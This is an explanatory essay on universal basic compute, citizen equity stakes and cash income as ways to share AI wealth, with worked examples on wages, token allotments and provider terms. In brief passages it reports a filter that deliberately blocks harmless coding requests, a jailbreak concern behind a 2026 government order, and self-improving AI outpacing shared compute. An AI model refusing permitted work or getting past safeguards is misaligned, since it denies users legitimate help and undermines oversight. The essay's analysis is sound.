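# Universal basic compute and citizen equity stakes: can ownership of AI distribute power as well as income?

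## What would be shared, and why shares instead of wages or cash?

Universal basic compute and universal basic capital are proposals for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence creates. Universal basic compute would give every person an allotment of AI computing capacity to use, sell or donate. Universal basic capital would give every person a right to part of the income that capital earns, usually through a fund or account holding company shares. Both are alternatives to universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has promoted all three at various times.

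The proposals are based on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Such systems run on compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. Companies measure and price language model use in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes. Each token is about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. A person could therefore receive a share of compute as time on chips or as a balance of tokens.

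Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A shareholder receives part of any dividend, can sell their shares and can usually vote at company meetings. A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to the state. Alaska's fund, built from oil revenue, pays residents a yearly dividend. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a national fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as Nathan Gardels reported in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

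### Three kinds of right

To own something can mean several things, and the proposals differ a good deal in which of them they would hand over.

An income right is a claim on the dividends, sale proceeds or other payments from an asset. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds airline shares receives part of the airline's profit each month, but she has no say over where the planes fly. A use right is permission to use something on terms that someone else sets. A library card lets its holder borrow books, but the library decides the opening hours, the length of the loan and which books to buy. A control right is the power to decide what happens to the asset. Members of a housing co-operative exercise one when they vote on the rent or elect the board.

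Someone who owns a bicycle outright can use it, earn income from it and control what happens to it. With companies, these rights are often separate. An ordinary share gives its holder income and some control, but not free use of the company's products, so an airline's shareholders still have to buy tickets. An allotment of compute is a right to use it, and yields income only if the holder may sell it. A citizen's dividend from a public wealth fund is a right to income, and the fund's managers vote its shares unless its rules give the votes to somebody else. A cash benefit gives no right over any company, even if a tax on AI companies pays for it.

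### Why income would move from workers to owners

Economists split national income into a labour share, paid to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. In developed countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains this stability using the example of hammers. A person with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, while a shortage of hands pushes wages up. As long as machines need people, owners who accumulate machines also make workers richer.

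American workers' share of income had already fallen from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before the present generation of AI, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). But the paper also includes a proof that, in a competitive economy where workers' share is high enough, automation can lower that share while raising wages.

AGI would break the link between hammers and hands. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works through the consequences in a model with two scarce inputs, compute and human labour. (Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.) He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work, and he assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing. Every job then has a price in compute: the amount a machine would need to do it. No employer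 will pay a worker more than that amount of compute costs, so the cost becomes a ceiling on the wage. In the simplest case, where machines do some of every kind of work, output comes to

output = A × (compute + human compute)

Here A is the value one unit of compute produces, and human compute is the amount of compute machines would need to replicate everyone's work. Labour's share of income is human compute divided by the sum in the brackets. This share falls towards zero because compute grows while human compute does not.

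Suppose a town has 100 workers. A machine needs 10 units of compute to do one worker's job, and each unit yields $5,000 a year, so each worker earns $50,000. Together the workers supply the equivalent of 1,000 units. The town's data centre starts with 500 units and then expands.

| Units of compute | Income from compute | Total wages | Labour's share | Payment to each worker from a 10% public stake |
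|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2.5 million | $5 million | 67% | $2,500 |
| 4,000 | $20 million | $5 million | 20% | $20,000 |
| 19,000 | $95 million | $5 million | 5% | $95,000 |

Wages in the town don't fall, but if ten of the hundred people own the data centre, the other ninety still live on $50,000 after average income has risen from $75,000 to $1 million. Bargaining over pay would do little for them, because a 10% rise is worth $5,000 and gives employers a reason to buy compute instead. A public stake of one tenth in the data centre would start as a modest bonus and end up paying each person almost twice the wage.

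The real transition might be harsher than the town example. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, but the proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The result no longer holds if people and data centres also compete for land and energy. Even when it does hold, some groups can lose. Once a machine can do the last task that required a certain skill, the pay for that skill drops to the cost of the compute that does the same work.

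The timing is uncertain. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, at about 10^21, or the equivalent of a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. But software may need much less computing power than a whole brain for a given job, and physical work may be automated much later than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which compute grows by about 22% a year and machines take over thinking work after about 11.5 years. Labour's share of income then settles near one half, and falls to zero only after machines take over physical work too, around year 92. Faster growth in compute would shorten both stages. The dates are illustrations, but a long period in which workers keep about half of income seems at least as plausible as a sudden collapse in their share.

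Some economists doubt that labour's share would ever reach zero, because people may go on paying for things that only a person can provide, such as a concert with human performers. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could keep labour's share high once machine-made goods become so plentiful that nobody wants more of them. He still expects the share to fall, because natural resources would stay scarce, people and governments might never have enough of some machine-made things, such as extra years of life or military equipment, and a human concert takes up an evening that better entertainment could fill. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector are currently less than 0.6% of GDP. Even if a few star performers kept labour's share above zero, most people would earn little of that income.

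The case for spreading ownership depends on how narrow ownership is today. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, by Trammell's figures, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest tenth own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels. Poorer households with wealth hold about half of it in housing, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. Many of the companies that would gain most are private, so small investors cannot buy their shares.

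### The OpenResearch cash study

Cash is the simpler remedy, and Altman helped to test it. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported in May 2026 that he had raised $60 million, including $14 million of his own money, for an experiment by the non-profit research organisation OpenResearch.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in which two non-profits enrolled 3,000 people in north central Texas and northern Illinois. Participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes in 2019 of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Of these, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys. The larger payment amounted to a 40% increase in household income. The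 researchers combined surveys with state employment records and phone diaries, and 96% of participants answered the final main survey, a high rate for a study of this length.

Recipients worked a little less. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the transfers, recipients' own income fell about $1,800 a year relative to the control group. Most of the freed time went to leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality and no significant effect on starting a business or finishing a degree. OpenResearch's earlier summary, *Key Findings*, reports a smaller fall in employment, about 2 percentage points. Including the transfers, recipients' households were still roughly $6,100 a year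 better off.

On average, other pilots have had the opposite effect on work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, which on average raised the share of people employed by 0.8 percentage points. The OpenResearch payments were larger or lasted longer than those in the comparable trials that Vivalt and colleagues discuss, which is a reason to give its result more weight than that of any other single pilot.

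In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that the transfers raised recipients' spending by at least $300 a month, with the largest increases in housing, food and cars. Recipients' savings and other assets seem to have grown modestly, but their debts grew too, and the effect on net worth was close to zero.

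The health results disappointed people who had hoped cash would make recipients healthier. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress fell and food security improved a great deal in the first year, but these gains then faded. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. OpenResearch suggests in *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?* that rising food prices and the end of pandemic aid may have eroded the early gains.

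### Altman's change of view

On 30 April 2026 Altman told Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once did. He now preferred collective ownership, "in compute or in equities". According to Asia Business Daily, he said that a fixed payment could still be useful, but that people will need to share in the gains themselves once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital.

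Altman favoured shared ownership before the interview and before the study's results. At a seminar at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the economist Anton Korinek asked him how to make growth inclusive, and Altman replied, "Make everybody an owner" (*Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022). He had already sketched an American Equity Fund, and the first OpenResearch results were more than two years away. In July 2025 he was calling the idea "Universal Basic Wealth", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. By 2026 his enthusiasm for cash had faded.

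The study gives that change only slight support. Nobody in it received shares or compute, so it cannot show that either would have done better than money. The fall in working hours doesn't favor ownership either, because people would have the same reason to work less if the $1,000 a month came as a dividend. Vivalt and colleagues treat research on Alaska's dividend as evidence about the same effect. The payments also went to low-income people for a fixed period while wages at the bottom were rising fast, which is close to the opposite of the economy Altman worries about.

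The finding on net worth supports his case more strongly. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, guessed at the 2022 seminar that people would be more likely to save shares than cash, so that over ten or twenty years a large part of the population might build up assets. Bartik and colleagues have since confirmed the part about cash, finding that three years of payments left almost no lasting wealth. It is still unknown whether people as short of money as these recipients would have held on to shares.

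Altman's better argument does not depend on the experiment. In the example town, a fixed $12,000 a year falls from 16% of average income at the start to about 1% at the end, while the payment from the public stake grows with the data centre. A legislature could get much the same result by tying a cash benefit to national income, and Restrepo lists both universal income and public ownership of compute as ways to spread the gains. Gale thought the choice between cash and shares would make little difference in the short run. Altman replied that someone given $3,000 resents Jeff Bezos when Amazon's share price goes up, while someone given an Amazon share is pleased.

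Another participant, Zoe Cremer, raised the question of power, which neither man had been discussing. She asked whether spreading ownership was preferable to letting citizens make the decisions. "I think we need to do both of them," Altman said. When he described the second task, he spoke of a constitution for AI and of distributing power to people within it, but did not mention shareholders.

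## What would universal basic compute give each person?

Altman introduced universal basic compute as an aside in May 2024, when the hosts of All-In, a podcast about technology and business, asked him about his study of cash payments. He wondered whether people might one day get a "slice of GPT-7's compute" instead of an income, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. GPT-7 would be a future version of OpenAI's language model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and they would own part of what AI produces.

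The idea grew out of the same attitude that had drawn Altman to cash, since a slice of compute would also leave decisions to the recipient. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he told the hosts that he was not a "super fan" of most government policies for poor people, and that people who simply received money would make good decisions. He did not say how large the slice would be or who would pay for it, and TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome it in place of a monthly payment.

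### From a slice to a trillion tokens

Altman wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

He put no figure on the budget. The closest he came was to hope that anyone in 2035 will be able to call on the intellectual capacity of everyone alive in 2025, which reads better as an aspiration than as the size of an allotment. Taken literally, it would give each person the computing power of eight billion brains. Even at the low end of Restrepo's range for a human brain, that is about 80,000 times the power of all the world's computers in 2023.

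Altman gave numbers in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von asked him on his podcast how people would survive if a few companies owned the AI. In This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), Altman offered two guesses. Everybody might get free use of something like GPT-7 and grow richer by using it, and it would not matter who owned the cluster, the linked chips that run the model. Or AI systems might discover new medicines and energy sources themselves, and most of the value would go to the cluster's owners. Society would then need a new way to share that value.

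For that second case he had what he called "a crazy idea". Suppose the world generates 20 quintillion tokens a year (20 × 10^18). Twelve quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system", and the world's eight billion people would divide the other eight quintillion equally. "So everybody gets 1 trillion tokens," he said. People could sell their tokens or pool them for an art project.

In fact everybody gets a billion:

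8 × 10^18 tokens ÷ 8 × 10^9 people = 10^9 tokens each

Giving each person a trillion tokens would take 8 × 10^21 tokens, 400 times the entire world output Altman had just assumed. He told Von that he was making the numbers up, so it would be unfair to treat the slip as a failed forecast. But the difference matters, because a person who owned a trillion tokens a year would have a thousand times as much as one who owned a billion.

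### What the tokens would be worth

A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000 tokens a second. Nobody could read a thousandth of that, and the only way to use it all is to run large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In June 2026 Altman said that the heaviest user at OpenAI was using about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. At that rate, a trillion tokens would last about ten months. Altman also said he had found someone outside the company who used even more.

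A billion tokens would last the same person about seven hours. But for someone who only chats with a model, it would provide roughly two million words a day for a year, far more than they could read.

The money value depends mostly on which model produces the tokens. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, cite a fall from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024 for models that reach the same score on a standard test. The lower figure will do for a cheap model. For a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, $10 per million is a reasonable round number, and is what OpenAI charged for GPT-5's output when it launched that model in August 2025. (Companies usually charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes, so a real bill would be lower.)

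| Yearly allotment | Cheap model, $0.06 per million tokens | Frontier model, $10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | $60 | $10,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | $60,000 | $10 million |

A billion tokens is worth nearly as much at frontier prices as the $12,000 a year that OpenResearch paid in its cash trial, but only $60 a year at the cheap model's price.

None of these values would hold in a real handout on this scale. Eight quintillion tokens at $10 per million come to $80 trillion, more than half of what the world economy produces in a year, and buyers do not have that much to spend on AI. If billions of people tried to sell at once, the price would collapse. This would most hurt those who had no use for the tokens, because, as Weeks points out in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, nobody can pay the rent with compute.

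### Whether the world could supply them

Litowitz and colleagues also estimate how many tokens the available electricity could support. They use a mid-range figure of 0.0005 watt-hours per token. At that rate, Altman's eight quintillion tokens would need 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as American power stations generate. A trillion tokens for each person would need about a thousand times as much.

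AI used between 53 and 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024, and the highest projection for 2028 is 326. If all of that electricity went into answering requests, and none into training, it would yield 225,000 tokens a day for each person on Earth, or about 82 million a year. Altman would give 40% of the total to the public, or 33 million tokens a year for each person. Data centres outside the United States might double that.

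A billion tokens each is some 15 to 30 times more than the 2028 projection would allow, and a trillion is 15,000 to 30,000 times more. The estimate holds energy use per token at its 2024 level, an assumption Litowitz and colleagues call deliberately conservative. Engineers have been cutting energy use per token quickly, and a thirtyfold improvement over several years would not be surprising. A billion tokens each therefore seems achievable within a decade or so, if the world chose to produce them. A trillion each would take much longer, unless the economy ran on very small models.

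### A number, a fraction or the chips themselves

Altman's remarks combine three designs that would treat people very differently. The first would give each person a fixed number of tokens, such as "1 trillion tokens", much as a phone plan includes 500 free minutes a month. The second would give people a fixed fraction of whatever the data centres can produce, such as eight quintillion tokens out of every twenty quintillion. The third would give people title to the chips themselves, which is the most natural meaning of owning part of the productivity.

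Different forms of universal basic compute can start out equal but quickly diverge in value. In a simple example, 100 people receive 40% of the output of a data centre that produces 250 billion tokens in its first year and sells them at $10 per million. Each person therefore begins with a billion tokens worth $10,000. Each year the price falls tenfold and output rises twentyfold. Better software, which also speeds up the old chips, multiplies output by four, and new chips multiply it by another five. A tenth of the original chips fail each year.

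| What each person holds | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed billion tokens | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| A fixed fraction of output | 1 billion tokens, $10,000 | 20 billion tokens, $20,000 | 400 billion tokens, $40,000 |
| The original chips, before power and repairs | 1 billion tokens, $10,000 | 3.6 billion tokens, $3,600 | 12.8 billion tokens, $1,280 |

The tenfold fall in price comes from Altman, who wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The twentyfold rise in output is an assumption.

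A fixed number of tokens is a poor source of income but a decent guarantee of service. A billion tokens will translate as many documents in the third year as in the first, but they will sell for only $100 because anyone can buy the same service at that price.

The amount of compute people consider enough would change, though. Altman said the top user at OpenAI had needed only about 100,000 tokens a month a little over six years before. At that rate, a billion tokens would have lasted more than 800 years, compared with seven hours in June 2026. He also expected the next phase to be AI that works constantly in the background without being asked, which would use even more tokens. A legislature would have to keep raising the allowance, as it does with a minimum wage.

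The law would also have to specify which model the tokens come from. Litowitz and colleagues give a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token depending on model size, so a supplier could meet its quota with a small model using a twentieth of the energy a large one needs. If the law specified a particular model, people would be left with it as it became outdated, but if it guaranteed the best model available, the cost of the scheme would depend on whatever AI companies built next.

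A fixed fraction needs no such revision. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise notes that universal basic capital needs no separate indexation. But the value of a fraction of compute depends on total spending on AI, which can shrink when prices fall. If output in the example rose only fivefold a year instead of twentyfold, each person's fraction would be worth $5,000 in the second year and $2,500 in the third.

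Litowitz and colleagues expect spending to grow. They cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal because cheaper power attracted new customers. Their recent example is the surge in demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025. The surge fits Jevons's pattern, but it is only one case in a young industry, and the pattern may not always hold.

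Somebody would also have to decide what each person gets a slice of. A slice of GPT-7's compute would be worth nothing once OpenAI retired GPT-7, unless it carried over to the next model. A slice of inference capacity, the compute used to run finished models, would exclude the training of new models, which uses 30 to 40% of AI electricity. A company could then shrink the public's portion by moving chips from inference to training.

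Both designs also have a storage problem, because a data centre can't save unused computing time for later. If people could save their tokens and many redeemed them in the same week, the supplier would need far more chips than usual, or people would have to queue. Tokens that expired monthly would avoid the rush, but then nobody could build up savings, which was one of the attractions of owning something instead of receiving cash.

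Title to hardware comes closest to ordinary ownership, and the owners pay for electricity, cooling and repairs. Litowitz and colleagues report that a training cluster of 3,000 chips has a hardware failure about every ten hours, which works out at one failure per chip every three or four years. Chips also lose value while they still work. Better software will get more out of an old chip, but only people who buy new chips benefit from advances in hardware. In the example, the 100 owners start with 40% of the data centre's output but have only about 1% in the third year. To keep their share, they would have to spend much of their income on new chips.

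The amounts of hardware are also tiny. If the power in the high projection for American AI in 2028 were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get less than five watts of continuous power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700 watts, so about 150 people would share one, or nearly 400 if they received only Altman's 40%. Because people can't use fractions of a chip separately, a company, trust or co-operative would have to hold the chips, replace them and sell the output. Each person would then own equity in that organization rather than hardware.

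A fixed fraction fits Altman's purposes best of the three, because it grows with AI and doesn't require eight billion people to become data centre investors. It would still be a claim on a service that other people run, so what each person got would depend on the terms of the claim.

### The "Right to AI", public clusters and co-operatives

No country gives its people an allotment of compute. OpenAI's own closest proposal is a "Right to AI". In August 2025, OpenAI argued in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* that access to AI should be treated as a right from which other rights would follow. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the set of OpenAI proposals that includes the national wealth fund, repeats the idea.

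Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* describes the right as affordable access to foundational models for schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities. "Affordable" implies that people would still pay something. In the passages that Gardels quotes, OpenAI adds that taking part in the AI economy should not require the most powerful models, only AI that is useful and cheap and that protects privacy. This is much less than a slice of GPT-7. People would have a right to use AI, much as a rule might guarantee every village electricity, but they would own nothing they could sell.

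OpenAI describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory", and has so far given them modest support. It offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, for work on these and related policies. At $10 per million tokens, $1 million in credits buys 100 billion tokens, which is what the company's heaviest user consumes in one month. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the proposals by June 2026.

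With a public cluster, a government instead owns or rents the chips and lends out time on them. California's legislature voted to create one, called CalCompute, for startups, researchers and community groups to share. It was part of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would also have required safety protocols and outside audits for the most powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* recounts that OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. The article argues that the "Right to AI" resembles CalCompute and that OpenAI's later proposals give reason to doubt its sincerity, though it acknowledges that the company may have objected mainly to a state making the rules. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, revived CalCompute and calls for a consortium to design the cluster.

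This kind of cluster would help a university laboratory that has a research idea but lacks the chips to pursue it. It would do little for a laid-off bookkeeper, who has no project to propose and could not sell her computing time. It would at least put the hardware under a public body, and voters could complain to their representatives about how it is run.

Members of the Inference Cooperative, a small member-owned service for running AI models, have a more direct say over its compute. On 25 November 2026 they approved a group to look after the co-operative's chips and cloud services. According to the co-operative's *Compute Working Group*, any member may join the group, which finds out what members want, proposes changes and maintains any hardware the co-operative owns. It can't change the compute infrastructure without the members' approval. If members don't agree on a proposal, the group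 goes dormant until there is real demand.

The co-operative gives its members a control right. It is the only arrangement here in which people decide, as users of the compute, where it comes from. But it covers only those who join, and a vote over their own servers gives a few enthusiasts no influence over the companies that train the largest models.

### Making AI cheap instead

Altman has never fully committed to the allotment. *Three Observations* mentions a compute budget, but the same sentence adds that "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" might have the desired effect. He expressed the same idea to Von when he first guessed that free use might be enough.

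OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) records a public discussion in April 2026 at which he mentioned universal basic compute as one of several ideas "with nice branding". He still thought it was better to give people access to compute than a monthly stipend, because people know what they need and are creative about getting it. But the only long-term way to democratise AI he really believed in was to make compute plentiful by building enough infrastructure and good enough models. He compared it with electricity, which did more for living standards by becoming cheap than it could have done as a fixed allowance.

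Past price declines support his argument. If AI that costs $60 today costs six cents in three years, a government that set up an elaborate token allotment might find after a few years that it was distributing something so cheap that people didn't need an allotment, just as they don't need one for web searches.

Altman's account of demand weakens the argument. At the same event, he said OpenAI used to discuss when its compute shortage would end, but he no longer thinks it ever will because demand has no limit. He warned that if the world builds too little compute, the richest people and companies will bid up the price and power will concentrate with them. Two months later, he told business customers that cost, which they had never raised before, was "all of a sudden a huge issue". Prices for a given quality of AI had kept falling, but customers' bills were growing because they wanted better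 models and far more tokens.

Whether cheap AI is enough depends on what people need it for. Someone who wants a medical letter explained needs only a good enough model, which will soon cost almost nothing. But someone in a lawsuit needs a model about as good as the other side's, and about as much computing time. The same is true of a small firm bidding against a large one, or a residents' group fighting a planning application. If AI gets cheaper for everyone, the weaker party in these contests is still at the same disadvantage.

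An equal allotment would help the weaker party only a little. By Altman's figures, a company that bought just 1% of the twelve quintillion tokens left to the market would have 120 million times as many as any one person received. He seems aware of the problem. In an April 2026 interview excerpted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, he described one possible future in which everyone feels ten times richer, while people who get a lot of compute and learn to use agents well become trillionaires. Brockman, OpenAI's president, hoped instead that universal access to compute would produce an extreme meritocracy. That hope is hard to reconcile with a market in which some competitors start with millions of times more compute than others.

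Cheap AI also doesn't replace a lost wage. As the price of tokens approaches zero, so does the income from selling them, and a person with free use of a capable model still has to buy food. In his second guess to Von, Altman described this case, in which the value goes to whoever owns the cluster, and low prices for users don't determine who owns it.

The allotment matters most while compute is scarce, which is also when it costs most to provide. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the April audience that what to use compute for would be among the most important questions society faces over the next few years. He wanted to build more of it quickly to avoid "painful trade-off questions". Providing Altman's eight quintillion tokens would require such a trade-off on a very large scale, since they would come out of the supply that hospitals, laboratories and companies were already bidding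 for.

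## Who would control the compute that people had been allotted?

People would use their allotted tokens on machines that a company owned or rented, and that company would still make most of the decisions. No provider has written terms for universal basic compute. The nearest guide is the contracts under which people use AI now: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. A law that created an allotment could impose very different terms, but these contracts show which powers companies keep when nobody makes them give any up.

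### What the provider decides

The provider chooses which model runs. OpenAI may discontinue a service if it gives notice and refunds any unused prepaid balance, so a person who received free tokens would get no refund. OpenAI's agreement with business customers lets them leave if an update makes the service materially worse. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will keep any particular feature. It also switches models in the middle of a task when Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, blocks a request. An older model then answers, and the user gets a notice.

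The provider also decides what the model refuses. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, because a filter that triggers early is harder to get around. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a filter it added in late June blocks even more requests for ordinary coding and debugging. The reasoning is sound, but a programmer who relied on her allotment for debugging would have no say in what the filters blocked.

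Providers keep records too. Anthropic requires customers' data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. Its consumer terms let people opt out of having their chats used for training, except for chats it flags for safety review. At OpenAI, flagged activity can lead to a review of other conversations on the same account, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A union might hesitate to use such a service to plan a strike.

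When capacity is short, the provider rations it. OpenAI does not promise uninterrupted service and forbids users from bypassing rate limits, which cap how much an account can use in a given time. Anthropic may limit how many messages a person sends in a given period. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension in June, many subscribers could spend up to half their weekly limit on it for the first week, and then had to buy credits. A billion tokens a year would be much less useful to a shopkeeper who could use them only in the middle of the night.

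Finally, the provider can end access. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that the person's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. It may also close a free account after a year without use, which would conflict with giving everybody an allotment. A user who objects can appeal to OpenAI's own support team. Most disputes after that go to a private arbitrator, one user at a time, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account or takes a small claim to court. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is more, so someone who lost a billion free tokens, worth about $10,000 at the frontier price used earlier, could claim at most $100.

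Altman imagined people selling, donating or pooling their tokens. OpenAI's prepaid credits, the closest thing it now sells to an allotment, allow almost none of this. Under its *Service credit terms* (2026), holders have no property right in their credits, which normally expire after a year, and the company may cancel them if the holder tries to sell, give or trade them. According to OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*, by November 2026 some customers could buy new credits for another person but couldn't pass on credits they already had.

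### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

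The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

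The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to offer the model only to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time an American AI company had received such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 customers, each approved by the government. OpenAI objected that this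 kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the default. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled the general release for 9 July.

Most people probably lost little in those weeks, because older models still worked. The government was not obviously wrong to want such a power, and Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. But a compute allotment for everyone on Earth would be very vulnerable to an order like the one Anthropic received, because about 95% of people are foreign nationals under US law. OpenAI also held its model back after only a request, so there was no order to challenge in court.

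### Zuckerberg's pledge

Six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, promised the public a much larger role. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, he argued that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, should not belong to a small group. He said people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence towards their own goals.

Zuckerberg describes this as a joint task for Meta, other leading AI companies and cloud providers, and gives no percentage, date or penalty, so it is looser than a promise to hand over most of Meta's compute. Billions of people would get free versions of Meta's AI. Those who wanted more compute would buy it in a "dynamic auction", which he says would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids also depend on how much money people have, so a parent with $50 to spend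 on researching a child's rare illness would lose to a marketing agency with $500. It is also unclear who would pay for the free versions. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that the essay omits advertising, which brings in almost all of Meta's money.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, objects in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) that the companies would still decide who gets what. She notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Meta is trying to catch up. Every personal agent in Zuckerberg's essay would depend on a few such owners, and she sums up his assurance as "trust us". Zuckerberg gives Meta's independent directors a new power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but he describes no similar check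 on how Meta divides its compute.

The pledge also has an arithmetic problem. Zuckerberg expects AI companies to set aside some compute for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system works on making itself better. He warns that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If it received 1% of the world's compute and became 100 times as efficient, it could do slightly more than the other 99% put together. With 10%, it could do about eleven times as much as everyone else could with the remaining 90%.

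The public's majority would therefore be real only if companies shared their better software as well as the chips. Zuckerberg sees the danger and suggests that several companies might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. But he also says that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, which gives a company a strong reason to keep better software to itself.

### What people could do with an allotment

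Even a share of compute on the provider's terms would give people some power, including independence from an employer. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allow an employer to take control of an account opened with a work email address. At OpenAI, the employer's administrator can then see what the worker has written and remove their access. Someone with her own compute could check her payslips for missing overtime or prepare a pay claim without her manager reading the draft. She could also keep working on a product after losing her job.

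Zuckerberg predicts that small teams with capable agents will soon be able to run sizable businesses. If he is right, more workers will have a credible alternative to their current job, which usually strengthens their bargaining position. The alternative helps less once their employer can replace them with a machine.

People could take on larger projects by pooling their compute. If 10,000 members of a nurses' union each gave a tenth of a billion-token allotment, the union would have a trillion tokens, about what OpenAI's heaviest user consumes in ten months. It could use them to compare staffing records with patient outcomes across every hospital that would release the data. Patients with a rare disease could pool their tokens for research that no drug company wants to fund.

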